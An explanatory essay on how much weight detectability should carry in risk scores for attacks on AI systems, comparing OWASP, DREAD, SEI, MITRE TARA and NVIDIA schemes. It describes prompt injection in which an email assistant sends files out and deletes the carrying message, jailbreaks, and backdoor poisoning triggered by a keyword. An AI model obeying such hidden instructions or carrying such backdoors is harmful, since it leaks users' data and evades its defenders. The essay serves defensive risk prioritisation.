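# How much weight detectability should have in risk scores for attacks on AI systems

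## What a risk score for AI attacks is meant to do

Organisations that build or run AI systems face more kinds of attack than they can defend against equally well. An attacker can persuade a chatbot to ignore its safety training, hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant will later read, or tamper with the data from which a model learns. Security teams therefore rank attacks by priority, usually with a risk score, which is a number or grade. Most scores combine the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. Some, though not most, also include a detection term, meaning any part of the score that depends on how likely the defender is to notice the attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, includes a factor for "observability". The difference matters because organisations use the ranking to allocate money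 and staff time.

### From a threat model to a ranked list

Teams begin with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a continuously revised guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, reduces threat modeling to three questions: which threats apply to the system in theory, how they could realistically happen, and what their impact would be.

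A good part of risk scoring is ruling out threats that don't need action. A company that only uses a supplier's finished model has no training pipeline of its own to protect, though it must judge whether the supplier protects its pipeline. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as email or a web browser, and hidden instructions in untrusted text it reads can in theory steer it. But if the only concern is a leak of company data, and the agent has no way to send data to an outsider, OWASP advises that the team can leave the risk untreated.

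Conventional threat modelling assumes that software behaves the same way every time. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes how AI systems differ. Their outputs vary from run to run. They take in data and instructions through a single stream of text, so a sentence in a file can work as a command. Agents with tools and memory can also turn one small failure into a series of failures. Microsoft advises teams to identify what they want to protect, including intangibles such as users' trust, before considering attackers.

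A risk score ranks the threats a team has identified, which helps the team decide what to fix first. OWASP tells teams to begin with the highest-risk threats and to favour defences that are cheap and quick. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds two further uses: choosing which risks to assess more closely and helping to set the thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable. The ranking also guides monitoring, which draws on the same budget as fixes. Logging prompts, tracing an agent's actions back to the input that caused them and paying people to read the alerts all cost money, and a team that trusts its ranking will spend that money on the threats near the top.

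Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) ask organisations to record the likelihood and impact of each threat and to use both in deciding what to deal with first. Their *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the recording step priority 1 for securing AI systems and points to new routes of attack such as data poisoning. It gives the ranking step priority 3, with the comment that standard cybersecurity practices apply. On this view, AI changes what organisations record but not how they rank threats. It is less obvious whether the standard method suits attacks that go undetected.

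### Likelihood, impact and exploitability

Impact is the harm an attack does if it succeeds. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) grades it from 0 to 3 and has the system's owner supply or confirm the grade, because it cannot be determined from the code alone. The same chatbot software might recommend films or drug doses. The researchers could not observe how the open-source projects in their experiments were really used, so they gave every attack the same impact grade rather than guess.

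Likelihood is the chance that an attack happens and works over a stated period or number of uses. According to OWASP, it depends on the attacker's access, skills, budget and motive, the number of possible attackers, the system's susceptibility, the record of past incidents, and the attacker's risk of getting caught.

Exploitability is a narrower measure of how easily an attacker can carry out an attack once someone knows of the weakness. An easy attack can still be unlikely if hardly anyone wants the result. OWASP gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs. A patient might cause a wrong diagnosis by painting their skin, but patients rarely gain from one. OWASP gives one possible exception, a diner who fakes a reaction to claim compensation from a restaurant.

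Estimates of likelihood depend heavily on exploitability, presumably because analysts can examine a system more easily than an attacker's motives. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), which scores weaknesses in the servers that connect AI models to outside tools, calculates likelihood by multiplying a published rating of how likely a weakness is to be exploitable in practice by two other factors. *RiskHarvester* (2025), a tool for ranking the passwords and keys that programmers leave in source code, multiplies the value of the asset by the ease of attack, with no separate term for whether anyone will attempt one.

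### A plain score on 1 to 5 scales

The usual recipe grades likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

risk score = likelihood × impact

The result ranges from 1 to 25. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) apply this scoring method to an AI assistant in healthcare, with grades that amount to the following.

| Grade | Likelihood | Impact |
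|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: needs an insider or unusual conditions | Negligible: no clinical harm |
| 2 | Unlikely: needs effort, stealth or some misconfiguration | Minor: a few non-critical patients, easy recovery |
| 3 | Possible: moderate effort is enough | Moderate: recoverable harm to one patient |
| 4 | Likely: known techniques, moderate defences | Major: serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many |
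| 5 | Almost certain: trivial, or already seen in the field | Catastrophic: danger to life or system-wide failure |

Nagaraja and Bahsi judge likelihood by an attack's technical difficulty and the specialist knowledge it requires, so their measure is close to exploitability. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them; Nagaraja and Bahsi also count instructions that an attacker types in directly. Such an attack takes no medical knowledge or special access, and it gets a 4 for likelihood. A missed diagnosis of a critical illness has an impact of 5, so that risk scores 4 × 5 = 20. Corrupted medication advice scores 4 × 4 = 16, an unauthorised procedure 3 × 4 = 12, and a mix-up between two patients' records 3 × 3 = 9.

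Nagaraja and Bahsi assign each risk the likelihood of its easiest route. Tampering with the model could also cause a missed diagnosis, but they put its likelihood at only 2 or 3, so it does not affect the score of 20. They accept that the ranking would change if the operator closed off the easier route.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same formula and sorts the products into four bands: critical (20 and above), high (12 to 19), medium (6 to 11) and low (5 or less). Direct prompt injection has likelihood 5 because automated tools exist for it. Weight poisoning, or tampering with the learned numbers that make up a model, has likelihood 1 because it takes large resources and there are no public tools for it. An attack with likelihood 1 can't score above 5, so weight poisoning is rated low even when its impact is the worst possible.

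Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a test chatbot that read customers' emails. An email with instructions scattered through it got the model to announce that the sender now had administrator rights and to print a list of users and passwords. The score was 4 × 5 = 20. They then stripped markup from incoming documents and marked email text as separate from the system's own instructions. Across 50 attack prompts, each run three times, the success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and the new score was 2 × 5 = 10. The test covered only one chatbot in a sandbox, and they concede that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment. Even so, it is odd that the score only halved when attacks succeeded less than a fifth as often.

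A 1 to 5 rating is an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not equal distances between steps. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) uses the example of satisfaction surveys, where someone who answers 5 is more satisfied than someone who answers 4, but the numbers don't show how much more. Multiplication needs that information. In medical physics, where teams multiply ratings in a similar way, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) warns that claims such as "twice the risk" are not formally valid, and that very different combinations of ratings can give the same product. On the plain AI scale, a rare catastrophe (2 × 5) and a constant nuisance (5 × 2) both score 10.

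The numbers assigned to the grades can decide which attack ranks higher. Suppose one attack has likelihood 5 and impact 3, and another has likelihood 2 and impact 5. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts the first ahead, 15 to 10. If the impact grades are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in the same order, the second leads by 32 to 20. *RiskHarvester* is open about making such a choice. It uses 1, 8, 40 and 100 for ease of attack and 1, 5, 40 and 100 for value, which its researchers settled on after three of them played two rounds of an estimation game. A valuable asset that is difficult to attack scores 800, and a low-value asset that is easy to attack scores 500. With plain grades from 1 to 4, the two would tie at 8.

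Microsoft has a different objection to multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that a low likelihood gives false comfort about a severe failure. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions sounds negligible, but a service that handles three billion interactions a day would see it 3,000 times daily. Microsoft would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The arithmetic is right, but the problem is partly that likelihood is measured per interaction. If the analyst estimates how likely the failure is over a year of the whole service, the answer is near certainty and the score is high. Microsoft's rule also gives a team no way to rank the threats within a long list of severe ones, and most teams then fall back on likelihood.

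### Three attacks, and what the plain score leaves out

Attack A is a public jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone can copy this one from the internet, and many people try it repeatedly. Megas and colleagues note that such techniques tend to appear in AI research journals before other security sources, so a defender who reads the journals can know the prompt too. When an attempt works, the model gives the forbidden answer and the harm follows at once. The severity of the harm depends on the deployment. OWASP asks whether a recipe for poison matters much if the same user could get it from many other AI systems.

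Attack B arrives by email. The message looks ordinary but contains hidden instructions, and an AI assistant with access to the mailbox follows them. It sends files to an outside address and then deletes the email that contained the instructions. According to OWASP, such a theft requires that an attacker can steer the model, and that the model can reach sensitive data and send data out. An email assistant often meets all three conditions. The programmer Simon Willison has sketched a message that asks the assistant to forward password-reset emails to a stranger and then remove them from the inbox. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how one untrusted email made the assistant in an email program submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail.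 The company treated the flaw as a high-priority incident and fixed it. Unlike that attack, Attack B also deletes the email that carried the instructions, which is the evidence the user was most likely to come across.

Attack C is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In this case, the model works normally until a particular word or pattern appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this feasible only if the attacker can reach the training data or pipeline, the operator is still retraining the model, and the filters on incoming data are weak. They add that tampering can go undetected if nobody verifies the model's integrity. An earlier edition of the OWASP guide describes poisoned samples that go unnoticed until someone finds an unexplained bias in the model.

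A plain likelihood × impact score treats these attacks alike. It measures how easily each could happen and how bad each would be, but not how long the attack would run before anyone intervened. Impact grades sometimes include an assumption about this anyway. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the mix-up of patients' records as only moderate partly because an audit can often reverse it, which assumes that someone checks the records.

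Past incidents are a poor guide to the missing piece. Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's August 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Data and model poisoning ranks fifth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Yet prompt injection would not have made the list on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. Attacks like B and C may also be undercounted because a theft or planted fault that nobody notices never becomes an incident report.

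Attack A is noticeable as it happens. B and C may go unnoticed for weeks or months, while files keep leaving the company or a faulty model keeps making decisions. If a team has already graded the likelihood and impact of all three as carefully as it can, should it raise the scores for B and C further because they are hard to notice?

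## What "detectability" means, and which way it should move a score

Several scoring schemes already have an entry for detectability or something like it, but they define it differently, and the differences can reverse its effect on the score. For example, attackers can find the prompt for Attack A, the public jailbreak, with a web search, which is a reason to score the attack higher. Defenders can also find the prompt and set a filter to catch it, which is a reason to score the attack lower. If an analyst writes "detectability: high" beside Attack A, a colleague can't tell which of the two facts the analyst meant.

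The table separates five meanings of "detectability". A high value means the thing is easy to find, notice, see or trace, and the last column gives its effect on the score.

| Meaning | Definition | Example | Effect of a high value on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker finds the weakness | Attack A: very easily, because the prompt is on the public internet | Raises it |
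| Detectability, in the defender's sense | The chance that a given defender, with given tools, notices the attack within a stated time | Attack B: low if nobody reviews outgoing email, much higher if software holds files going to a new address | Lowers it |
| Ease of finding the flaw in testing | Whether a tester or a tool can find the flaw before anyone attacks | Attack B: a reviewer can see from the design that the assistant sends email without asking the user | Raises the priority of the repair, because the repair is cheap |
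| Perceptibility to a person | Whether someone looking at the material would see the tampering | Attack B: the user sees an ordinary message | Lowers it, but only where a person is the monitor |
| Traceability | Whether the defender can work out afterwards what happened and who did it | Attack A from a throwaway account: the defender notices at once and never learns who it was | Lowers it, through impact or likelihood |

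Whether Attacks B and C should score higher depends on how likely the defender is to notice them. The other meanings of "detectability" matter here because analysts keep confusing them with this one.

### How easily an attacker finds the weakness

DREAD is a Microsoft scoring scheme named for its five factors: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the version in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of a 2003 security guide, a team rates each factor from 1 to 3 and adds up the ratings. A total of 12 to 15 is high risk, 8 to 11 medium and 5 to 7 low. Discoverability gets a 3 if published information explains the attack and a 1 if the bug is obscure, so obscurity lowers the score.

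One of the chapter's examples is an attacker who picks up passwords by monitoring the network. The chapter rates this attack 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 12, which is high risk. Someone who only listens to a network leaves few traces, but the total doesn't reflect that. If the weakness had been more obscure, with a 1 for Discoverability, the total would have been 11 and the risk only medium. The chapter is also inconsistent about its scale, since the text suggests 1 for high and 3 for low but the rating table uses the reverse.

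The University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a chapter of course notes, has a finer scale. A weakness scores 0 if it is hard to discover, 8 if it is already in the public domain, and 10 if anyone can find it in a web address or form. Microsoft no longer uses DREAD internally, according to the notes, but companies and government bodies still do.

One argument for leaving discoverability out of the ranking is that a defender can't count on attackers failing to look. According to the security company Cyral, the first published version of DREAD gave every threat a 10 for discoverability, which adds the same amount to every total and so can't change the order. This argument seems right for techniques that work on any popular model, because attackers share them. It is less convincing for a gap in one company's private training pipeline, since an attacker who never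 hears of the gap is less likely to use it this year.

The 2013 and 2017 editions of OWASP's Top 10, a list of the main risks to web applications, used a scoring factor called "detectability", which meant much the same as DREAD's Discoverability. According to OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017), the compilers averaged three ratings from 1 to 3, for prevalence, detectability and ease of exploit, and multiplied the average by a rating for technical impact. An easily detected weakness got a 3, which raised its risk score.

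The effect is easiest to see in the entry for insufficient logging and monitoring, a weakness that keeps defenders from noticing attacks. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) gives it 2 for exploitability, 3 for prevalence, 1 for detectability and 2 for impact. The average of the first three is 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4.0, and the entry ranks tenth out of ten. If OWASP had used the defender's sense and given detectability a 3 because attacks on such a system go unnoticed, the score would have been about 5.3 and the entry would have ranked eighth. The 1 is correct by OWASP's own definition, since an outsider can't easily tell what a system logs, but a reader who takes the column in the defender's sense will wrongly conclude that attacks on such a system are easy to notice.

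OWASP's own contributors have mixed up the two senses. In 2023 its volunteers were drafting a similar list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs talk to each other. In *Risk factors in all categories need rewrite*, the GitHub user planetlevel complained that most of the draft's detectability entries described how to detect exploits, for example through logging. They should have described how hard the vulnerability is to discover, on a scale from 1 (practically impossible) to 9 (automated tools exist). *OWASP/API-Security issues and pull requests*, Ecosyste.ms' index of the project's discussions, lists the complaint as closed. The drafters' confusion is understandable, because most people who see "detectability" in a security document will think of catching an attacker.

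### How easily a tester finds the flaw

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes coding rules and ranks them by how urgently a team should fix code that breaks them. The ranking multiplies three values, each from 1 to 3: severity, likelihood and remediation cost. Remediation cost depends on whether an analysis tool can reliably find violations by itself ("Detectable") and whether a repair tool can reliably fix them ("Repairable"). It is 1 if neither is true, 2 if one is and 3 if both are. Despite the name, a higher remediation cost therefore means that remediation takes less work.

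In SEI's table of rules for the C programming language, EXP30-C and EXP42-C differ only in that tools can find violations of EXP42-C. Both have medium severity, a probable likelihood and a reliable automatic repair. EXP30-C scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and EXP42-C scores 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, which puts it in the top priority level. There it ties with EXP33-C, a high-severity rule whose violations tools can't reliably find (3 × 2 × 2 = 12).

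This is sensible for a team with a large body of old code and limited time, because fixing what the tools can find and repair removes the most trouble per hour. SEI designed the metric for such projects and says it doesn't apply to new development.

It would be a poor way to rank attacks by danger, though. A reviewer could find the flaw behind Attack B in an afternoon, by noticing that the assistant both reads strangers' email and sends files without approval. Requiring the user's approval would be a fairly easy fix, so Attack B would move up. Attack C would move down, because its planted behaviour is in the model's learned weights, where a code scanner can't find it. A team that used the SEI column to measure stealth would rank its hardest problem last.

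### What a person can see, and what the records show afterwards

Researchers often call an attack stealthy because people can't see it. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) defines adversarial attacks partly by changes to the input that humans don't perceive. Whether humans can perceive an attack matters if a human is the only monitor, but many AI systems have no human reading each input, and software doesn't detect the same things people do. The hidden instructions in Attack B might be white text on a white background, which the user can't see but a filter can read in the raw text as easily as the rest of the message.

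An attack can also be fully visible and still go undetected. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and works up to a forbidden one over a conversation. Nothing in it is hidden, but a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it, because the early messages are harmless and each later one goes only a little further. Imperceptibility is therefore evidence about one kind of monitor, and a score should count it only as far as the defender relies on that kind.

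Traceability is how easily a defender can find the source of an attack after noticing it. With Attack B, the defender of the email assistant may learn that files have gone but not which message caused it, because the attack deletes that message. With Attack C, the poisoned examples may have come from a web page that the company copied two years ago and that no longer exists.

Poor traceability can raise a score in two ways. It can raise impact by making the clean-up slower and less certain. In his complaint about the API list, planetlevel counts accountability as part of impact, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Poor traceability can also raise likelihood by making an attack more attractive to attempt, and OWASP's guide to AI security already counts the attacker's risk of getting caught under likelihood. If a team has graded impact and likelihood carefully, adding traceability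 again in a detection term would be double counting.

### Why an attack has no detectability of its own

The defender's sense is the hardest to score because it depends on three things at once: the attack, the monitor and the time limit. If T is the time to detection, meaning the time from the start of a successful attack until the defender notices it, the definition is

detectability (attack, monitor, t) = probability that T ≤ t

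Leave out the monitor or the time limit and the number has no definite value.

Suppose a company's security staff review a sample of outgoing email once a week, and each review has a 40% chance of catching Attack B while the theft continues. If the reviews are independent, the chance of catching it within four weeks is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Analysts would call the attack hard or easy to detect depending on whether they were thinking of the first week or the first month. If the company also held every file going to a new outside address until an employee approved it, the chance of catching the same attack might be 90% within the hour.

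The description of the monitor has to include its false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. A monitor that raised an alert for every outgoing email would flag Attack B every time, but it would be useless because staff would soon stop reading the alerts. The score should use the chance of noticing an attack when the monitor is set to produce no more false alarms than staff can handle.

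Even the ranking of two attacks by stealth can depend on the defender. A company that logs everything its email assistant does but never tests its models after retraining will probably notice Attack B before Attack C. A second company keeps no email logs but compares each retrained model with a trusted earlier version on a large set of test inputs. It has some chance of noticing Attack C and very little chance of noticing Attack B.

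How hard an attacker tries to hide is separate from how detectable the attack is. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, lists stealth, time frame and persistence among the characteristics of an adversary's intent. Stealth in this sense helps a team guess what an attacker will attempt. But good monitoring can still catch a careful attacker, and a careless one can go unnoticed for months in a company where nobody is looking.

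General statements about stealth still have some value. A model poisoned as in Attack C will pass most ordinary tests, whoever runs them, and a newcomer should know that. OWASP acknowledges that its Top 10 has to deal with typical cases and that the people who run an application can judge their own risks more precisely. A published detectability rating is likewise best treated as a first guess, which the team replaces once it has looked at its own monitoring.

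### A study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan ran into several of these problems at once. They took 56 attacks on language models from research papers, eight for each of seven types, and had three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) score them under four schemes. Two of the schemes were DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, a longer method with separate factors for ease of discovery and for intrusion detection. The other two were CVSS, the industry's standard severity score for software flaws, and SSVC, which sorts flaws with a decision tree. The researchers checked the models' reasoning, averaged the three scores for each factor and rounded the result. The models are now long out of date, so the study is no guide to how well AI could score attacks today, but it is useful as a record of what happens when scorers meet an ambiguous factor.

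The researchers' main complaint was that the scores barely varied, so the schemes couldn't be used to distinguish one attack from another. DREAD's Discoverability scores were mostly 5 or 6 out of 10 and averaged between 5.1 and 5.6 for every type of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan took these middling values to mean that the attacks were "challenging to detect", and added that this made poisoning attacks particularly dangerous.

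That gets DREAD backwards, because a low Discoverability rating reduces the total. One poisoning attack, which tampers with the documents a model retrieves, got 7, 6, 6 and 6 on the first four factors and a 4 for Discoverability, for an average of 5.8. If the 4 meant "hard to notice, and so more dangerous", it should be a 7 on a reversed scale, and the average would be 6.4. The mistake did little damage overall, mainly because the scores stayed close to the middle of the scale. For most of the 56 attacks, reversing the scale would only turn a 5 into a 6 or a 6 into a 5, which would move the average by 0.2.

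Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought GPT-4o made a different mistake when it gave a Discoverability of 8 to GCG, a jailbreak that other researchers had published in 2023. The other two models gave it 6. GPT-4o had scored how aware researchers were of the threat. After Mansour Bahar and Wazan explained that the factor meant how easily someone could discover the threat, GPT-4o lowered its score to 5. But Microsoft gives the highest rating when published information explains the attack, and the University of Wisconsin scale gives an 8 to a weakness in the public domain. By either standard, 8 was a better score than 5. The same reasoning would give a high Discoverability to all 56 attacks, since they all came from the research literature.

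The Intrusion Detection factor in the OWASP Risk Rating is much closer to the defender's sense. It rates how difficult the attack is to detect, from 1 to 10, so a high score means that detection is poor. Mansour Bahar and Wazan say that this factor hardly varies either, with medians around 5 and 6 across the seven types, but their own scores don't support this. The averages below come from the eight scores they list for each type.

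| Type of attack | Lowest and highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks (the attacker can see the model's internals) | 4 to 5 | 4.88 |
| Evasion (small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer) | 5 to 7 | 6.25 |
| Prompt injection | 6 to 8 | 6.63 |
| Model inference (working out whether the training data included a given item) | 6 to 8 | 6.75 |
| Black-box jailbreaks (the attacker sees only the model's answers) | 6 to 8 | 6.88 |
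| Model extraction (getting private data or hidden instructions out of a model) | 7 to 8 | 7.25 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5 to 9 | 7.25 |

The medians run from 5 for white-box jailbreaks to 7.5 for poisoning. Five of the seven averages printed in the study are too high, by at most a quarter of a point. The study also gives the relative spread of the poisoning scores as 15%, but the listed scores give about 19%. These errors don't affect the main pattern, which is that the models rated poisoning well over two points harder to notice than white-box jailbreaks. On DREAD's Discoverability, the same two types got 5.4 and 5.5. Detectability and Discoverability evidently measure different things, and only detectability separates an attack like C from a jailbreak.

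Mansour Bahar and Wazan missed the pattern partly because of how they tested for variation. They calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, within each type of attack. A factor that gave every jailbreak a 5 and every poisoning attack a 7 would show no variation on that test, even though it would help a team decide which of the two to deal with first.

It is harder to say whether the gap between jailbreaks and poisoning is real, because the averages hide large disagreements among the models. The three models scored Intrusion Detection at 3, 8 and 9 for DAN, a widely shared black-box jailbreak much like Attack A. For indirect instruction injection, the technique behind Attack B, they gave 3, 9 and 8. Both averages round to 7, so a well-known prompt typed into a chatbot is rated just as hard to notice as a theft by hidden instructions. For IRIS, another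 jailbreak, the scores were 3, 9 and 10. The researchers found no significant errors in the scores for black-box jailbreaks and left them unchanged.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine known software flaws that already had human scores, but only under CVSS and SSVC. Neither scheme has a factor for discovery or detection, so the comparison left those factors untested. They also found that GPT-4o gave identical scores to two different jailbreaks under the OWASP method. When they asked for distinct evaluations, it changed three factors by one point each. Some of the similarity in scores that they attributed to the schemes may therefore have come from the models doing the scoring.

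One possible explanation for the spread from 3 to 10 is that GPT-4o applied the scale in reverse. Another is that its score was based on a provider that screens every prompt, while the others were based on a chatbot with no logs, in which case all three could have been right. Mansour Bahar and Wazan come close to this second explanation when they list Intrusion Detection among the factors that lack relevance without context about the target. They treat this as a fault in the scheme, but their own exercise has the same fault, because it didn't specify a deployment for the attacks. If they had specified a system, a monitor and a time limit, the three models would at least have scored the same situation.

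## Existing schemes and how much detection counts in each

A scheme's formula limits how much a detection rating can affect the risk score. In the study of 56 attacks, three AI models gave the same jailbreak ratings ranging from 3 to 10 for Intrusion Detection. The score averages eight factors, including this one, so a 7-point gap would change it by less than a point. Under another formula, a disagreement about detection could more than double the score.

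A simple way to compare schemes is to move the detection rating from the easiest attacks to detect to the hardest, while holding every other rating fixed. The resulting change in the score is the most that stealth can contribute.

### One of eight likelihood factors in the OWASP Risk Rating

The OWASP Risk Rating is a general method for web applications. OWASP describes risk as likelihood × impact, but in practice a team averages each side separately and looks up the result in a grid. The likelihood side is:

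likelihood = (skill level + motive + opportunity + size of the group of attackers + ease of discovery + ease of exploit + awareness + intrusion detection) ÷ 8

Each factor has a few options with ratings between 0 and 9. Intrusion detection is rated 1 if the application actively detects attacks, 3 if it keeps logs that someone reviews, 8 if it keeps logs that nobody reviews, and 9 if it keeps no logs. Likelihood is the average of eight factors, so raising this rating from 1 to 9 adds 1.0 to likelihood and nothing to impact.

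Most of that reduction comes from reading the logs. If a company starts logging its email assistant's actions but never reads the logs, the likelihood score falls by 0.125. Assigning someone to review them lowers the score by another 0.625. This seems about right, since unread logs help with an investigation but rarely lead to one.

A full point of likelihood often does not change the final grade. OWASP rates likelihood as low if the average is below 3, medium if it is at least 3 but below 6, and high if it is 6 or more. The intrusion detection rating can change the band only if the other seven factors average roughly 2.1 to 3.3 or 5.6 to 6.7. OWASP's own example has a likelihood of 4.375, with intrusion detection rated 2. Raising that rating to 9 gives 5.25 and lowering it to 1 gives 4.25, so the likelihood is medium at any detection rating.

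Attack B, the email that makes an assistant send out files, would probably have a high likelihood with or without detection. Suppose the attacker needs some technical skill (3) and no special access (9), expects a high reward (9), and could be anyone on the internet (9), and the weakness is easy to discover (7), easy to exploit (5) and obvious to attackers (6). The likelihood is then 6.1 with active detection and 7.1 with no logs. When a change in detection moves the likelihood to a different level, the overall severity changes by one step, for example from high to critical if the impact is high.

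A more basic problem is that the four options describe the application's monitoring, not the attack. If a company reviews all its model's answers, the poisoned model in Attack C and a crude attack that fills the logs with errors both get a 3. Read literally, the factor gives nearly the same rating to every attack on one well-logged application, so it does little to rank them and is more useful for comparing applications. The AI models in the study of 56 attacks avoided this problem by using ratings such as 5, 6 and 7, which aren't among OWASP's options. OWASP lets teams customise the options, though, and its own example uses a 2.

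OWASP scores traceability separately from detection, and traceability can count for more. Its factor, "loss of accountability", is one of four for technical impact and runs from 1 for an attacker whom the company can fully trace to 9 for a completely anonymous one. Going from 1 to 9 raises technical impact by 2.0. But OWASP prefers business impact to technical impact when a team has good information about it, and none of the four business factors covers traceability. In the worked example, accountability is rated 8 and technical impact is 7.25. OWASP instead uses the business impact of 2.25 and grades the overall severity as low, so the accountability rating has no effect.

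OWASP also lets teams weight the factors. If intrusion detection had twice the weight of each other likelihood factor, raising its rating from 1 to 9 would add about 1.8 to the likelihood score. It would need seven times the weight of each other factor to make up half of that score. Detection can therefore have a quite different weight in a customised OWASP score than in the standard one, even though both have the same name.

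### MITRE's TARA, where the team sets the weight

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, leaves still more to the team. Its method for assessing military systems, TARA, deals with skilled attackers who try to keep a lasting foothold in a network. Wynn, Whitmore and colleagues (2011), in *Threat Assessment & Remediation Analysis (TARA)*, rank attacks with a spreadsheet of criteria such as impact, restoration costs, downtime, the sophistication an attack requires and the likelihood of attribution. Detection is another criterion. Each gets a grade from 1 to 5 and a weight, and the score also runs from 1 to 5. If the weights add up to 1, the calculation amounts to:

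risk score = sum of (weight × grade)

For some criteria, such as sophistication, a higher grade lowers the score, because the default model assumes that attacks needing great skill are less likely. Any one criterion can move the score by at most four times its weight.

Wynn and colleagues then demonstrate the method on a network switch and a gateway for internet telephone calls, using 25 known attack patterns. For this example they set the weights of detection, attribution, and the adversary's skills and resources to zero, without explaining why. This is surprising because the method is aimed at attackers who want to stay in a network, and such attackers have good reason to avoid notice.

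The 17 attacks in the resulting table score between 2.5 and 4.3, so even a small weight for detection could have changed their order. For example, a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker secretly sits between two parties who think they are communicating directly, scores 3.8, while simple script injection scores 4.2. Suppose detection had a weight of 0.1, the other weights shrank in proportion, and a higher grade meant an attack was harder to notice. If the man-in-the-middle attack got a 5 for detection and the script injection a 1, their scores would be 3.92 and 3.88, and the order would reverse.

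In any weighted score, a criterion's effect on the ranking depends on how much the other criteria vary, as well as on its own weight. If most attacks on the list are about equally harmful and equally likely, a criterion with a weight of only 0.1 can decide their order.

*Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA)* (Wynn, 2014), a later account of the method, offers one possible reason to leave detection out. It assumes that a capable attacker will get past the security perimeter and that the system's security features do little to stop one. An analyst who assumes that monitoring barely works gains little from rating how well it works against each attack. Wynn doesn't draw this conclusion, and says that TARA prescribes no particular scoring model. Past assessments used both plain grids of likelihood and impact and weighted lists of factors.

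MITRE's *Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA) Training Workshop* (2020) offers five calculators. The standard one multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. Three others redefine likelihood or impact or split one of them into parts, and none of these four has a detection term. The fifth is a custom calculator, whose example includes a "Stealth" factor with a weight of 0.1. An attack scores 1 for Stealth if it is obvious without monitoring, 2 if specialised monitoring could detect it and 3 if it is undetectable. Raising Stealth from 1 to 3 adds 0.2 to the overall score, which also runs from 1 to 3.

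These grades describe the attack and leave out the defender's monitoring, whereas OWASP's do the reverse. An attack that specialised monitoring could catch therefore gets a 2 whether or not the company has that monitoring. A detectability rating would have to account for both the attack and the monitoring.

The custom calculator can also lower the score of a stealthy attack, because its likelihood factor, which has a weight of 0.3, depends on whether anyone has seen the attack in the wild. A well-known, obvious attack in widespread use gets 3 for likelihood and 1 for stealth, which together add 1.0 to its score. An undetectable attack with only unconfirmed indications gets 1 and 3, which add 0.6. If nobody has confirmed the second attack because nobody can see it, its stealth has lowered its score by 0.4 points. A team that uses past sightings as its evidence of likelihood would need a much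 larger stealth weight to offset this effect.

### A multiplier in NVIDIA's framework

Detection counts for far more in the framework of the chip maker NVIDIA, which applies from August 2025. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score hazards of all kinds, including attacks, with a three-part product. The approach resembles failure analysis in engineering, where teams also multiply a detection rating by the others. NVIDIA gives the formula in a short form and a longer one:

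risk = likelihood × severity × observability

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). The other four terms take these values:

| Term | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easily detectable | Hard to detect | Latent fault |
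| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Confusingly, a high value for "observability" or "detectability" means the hazard is hard to observe or detect.

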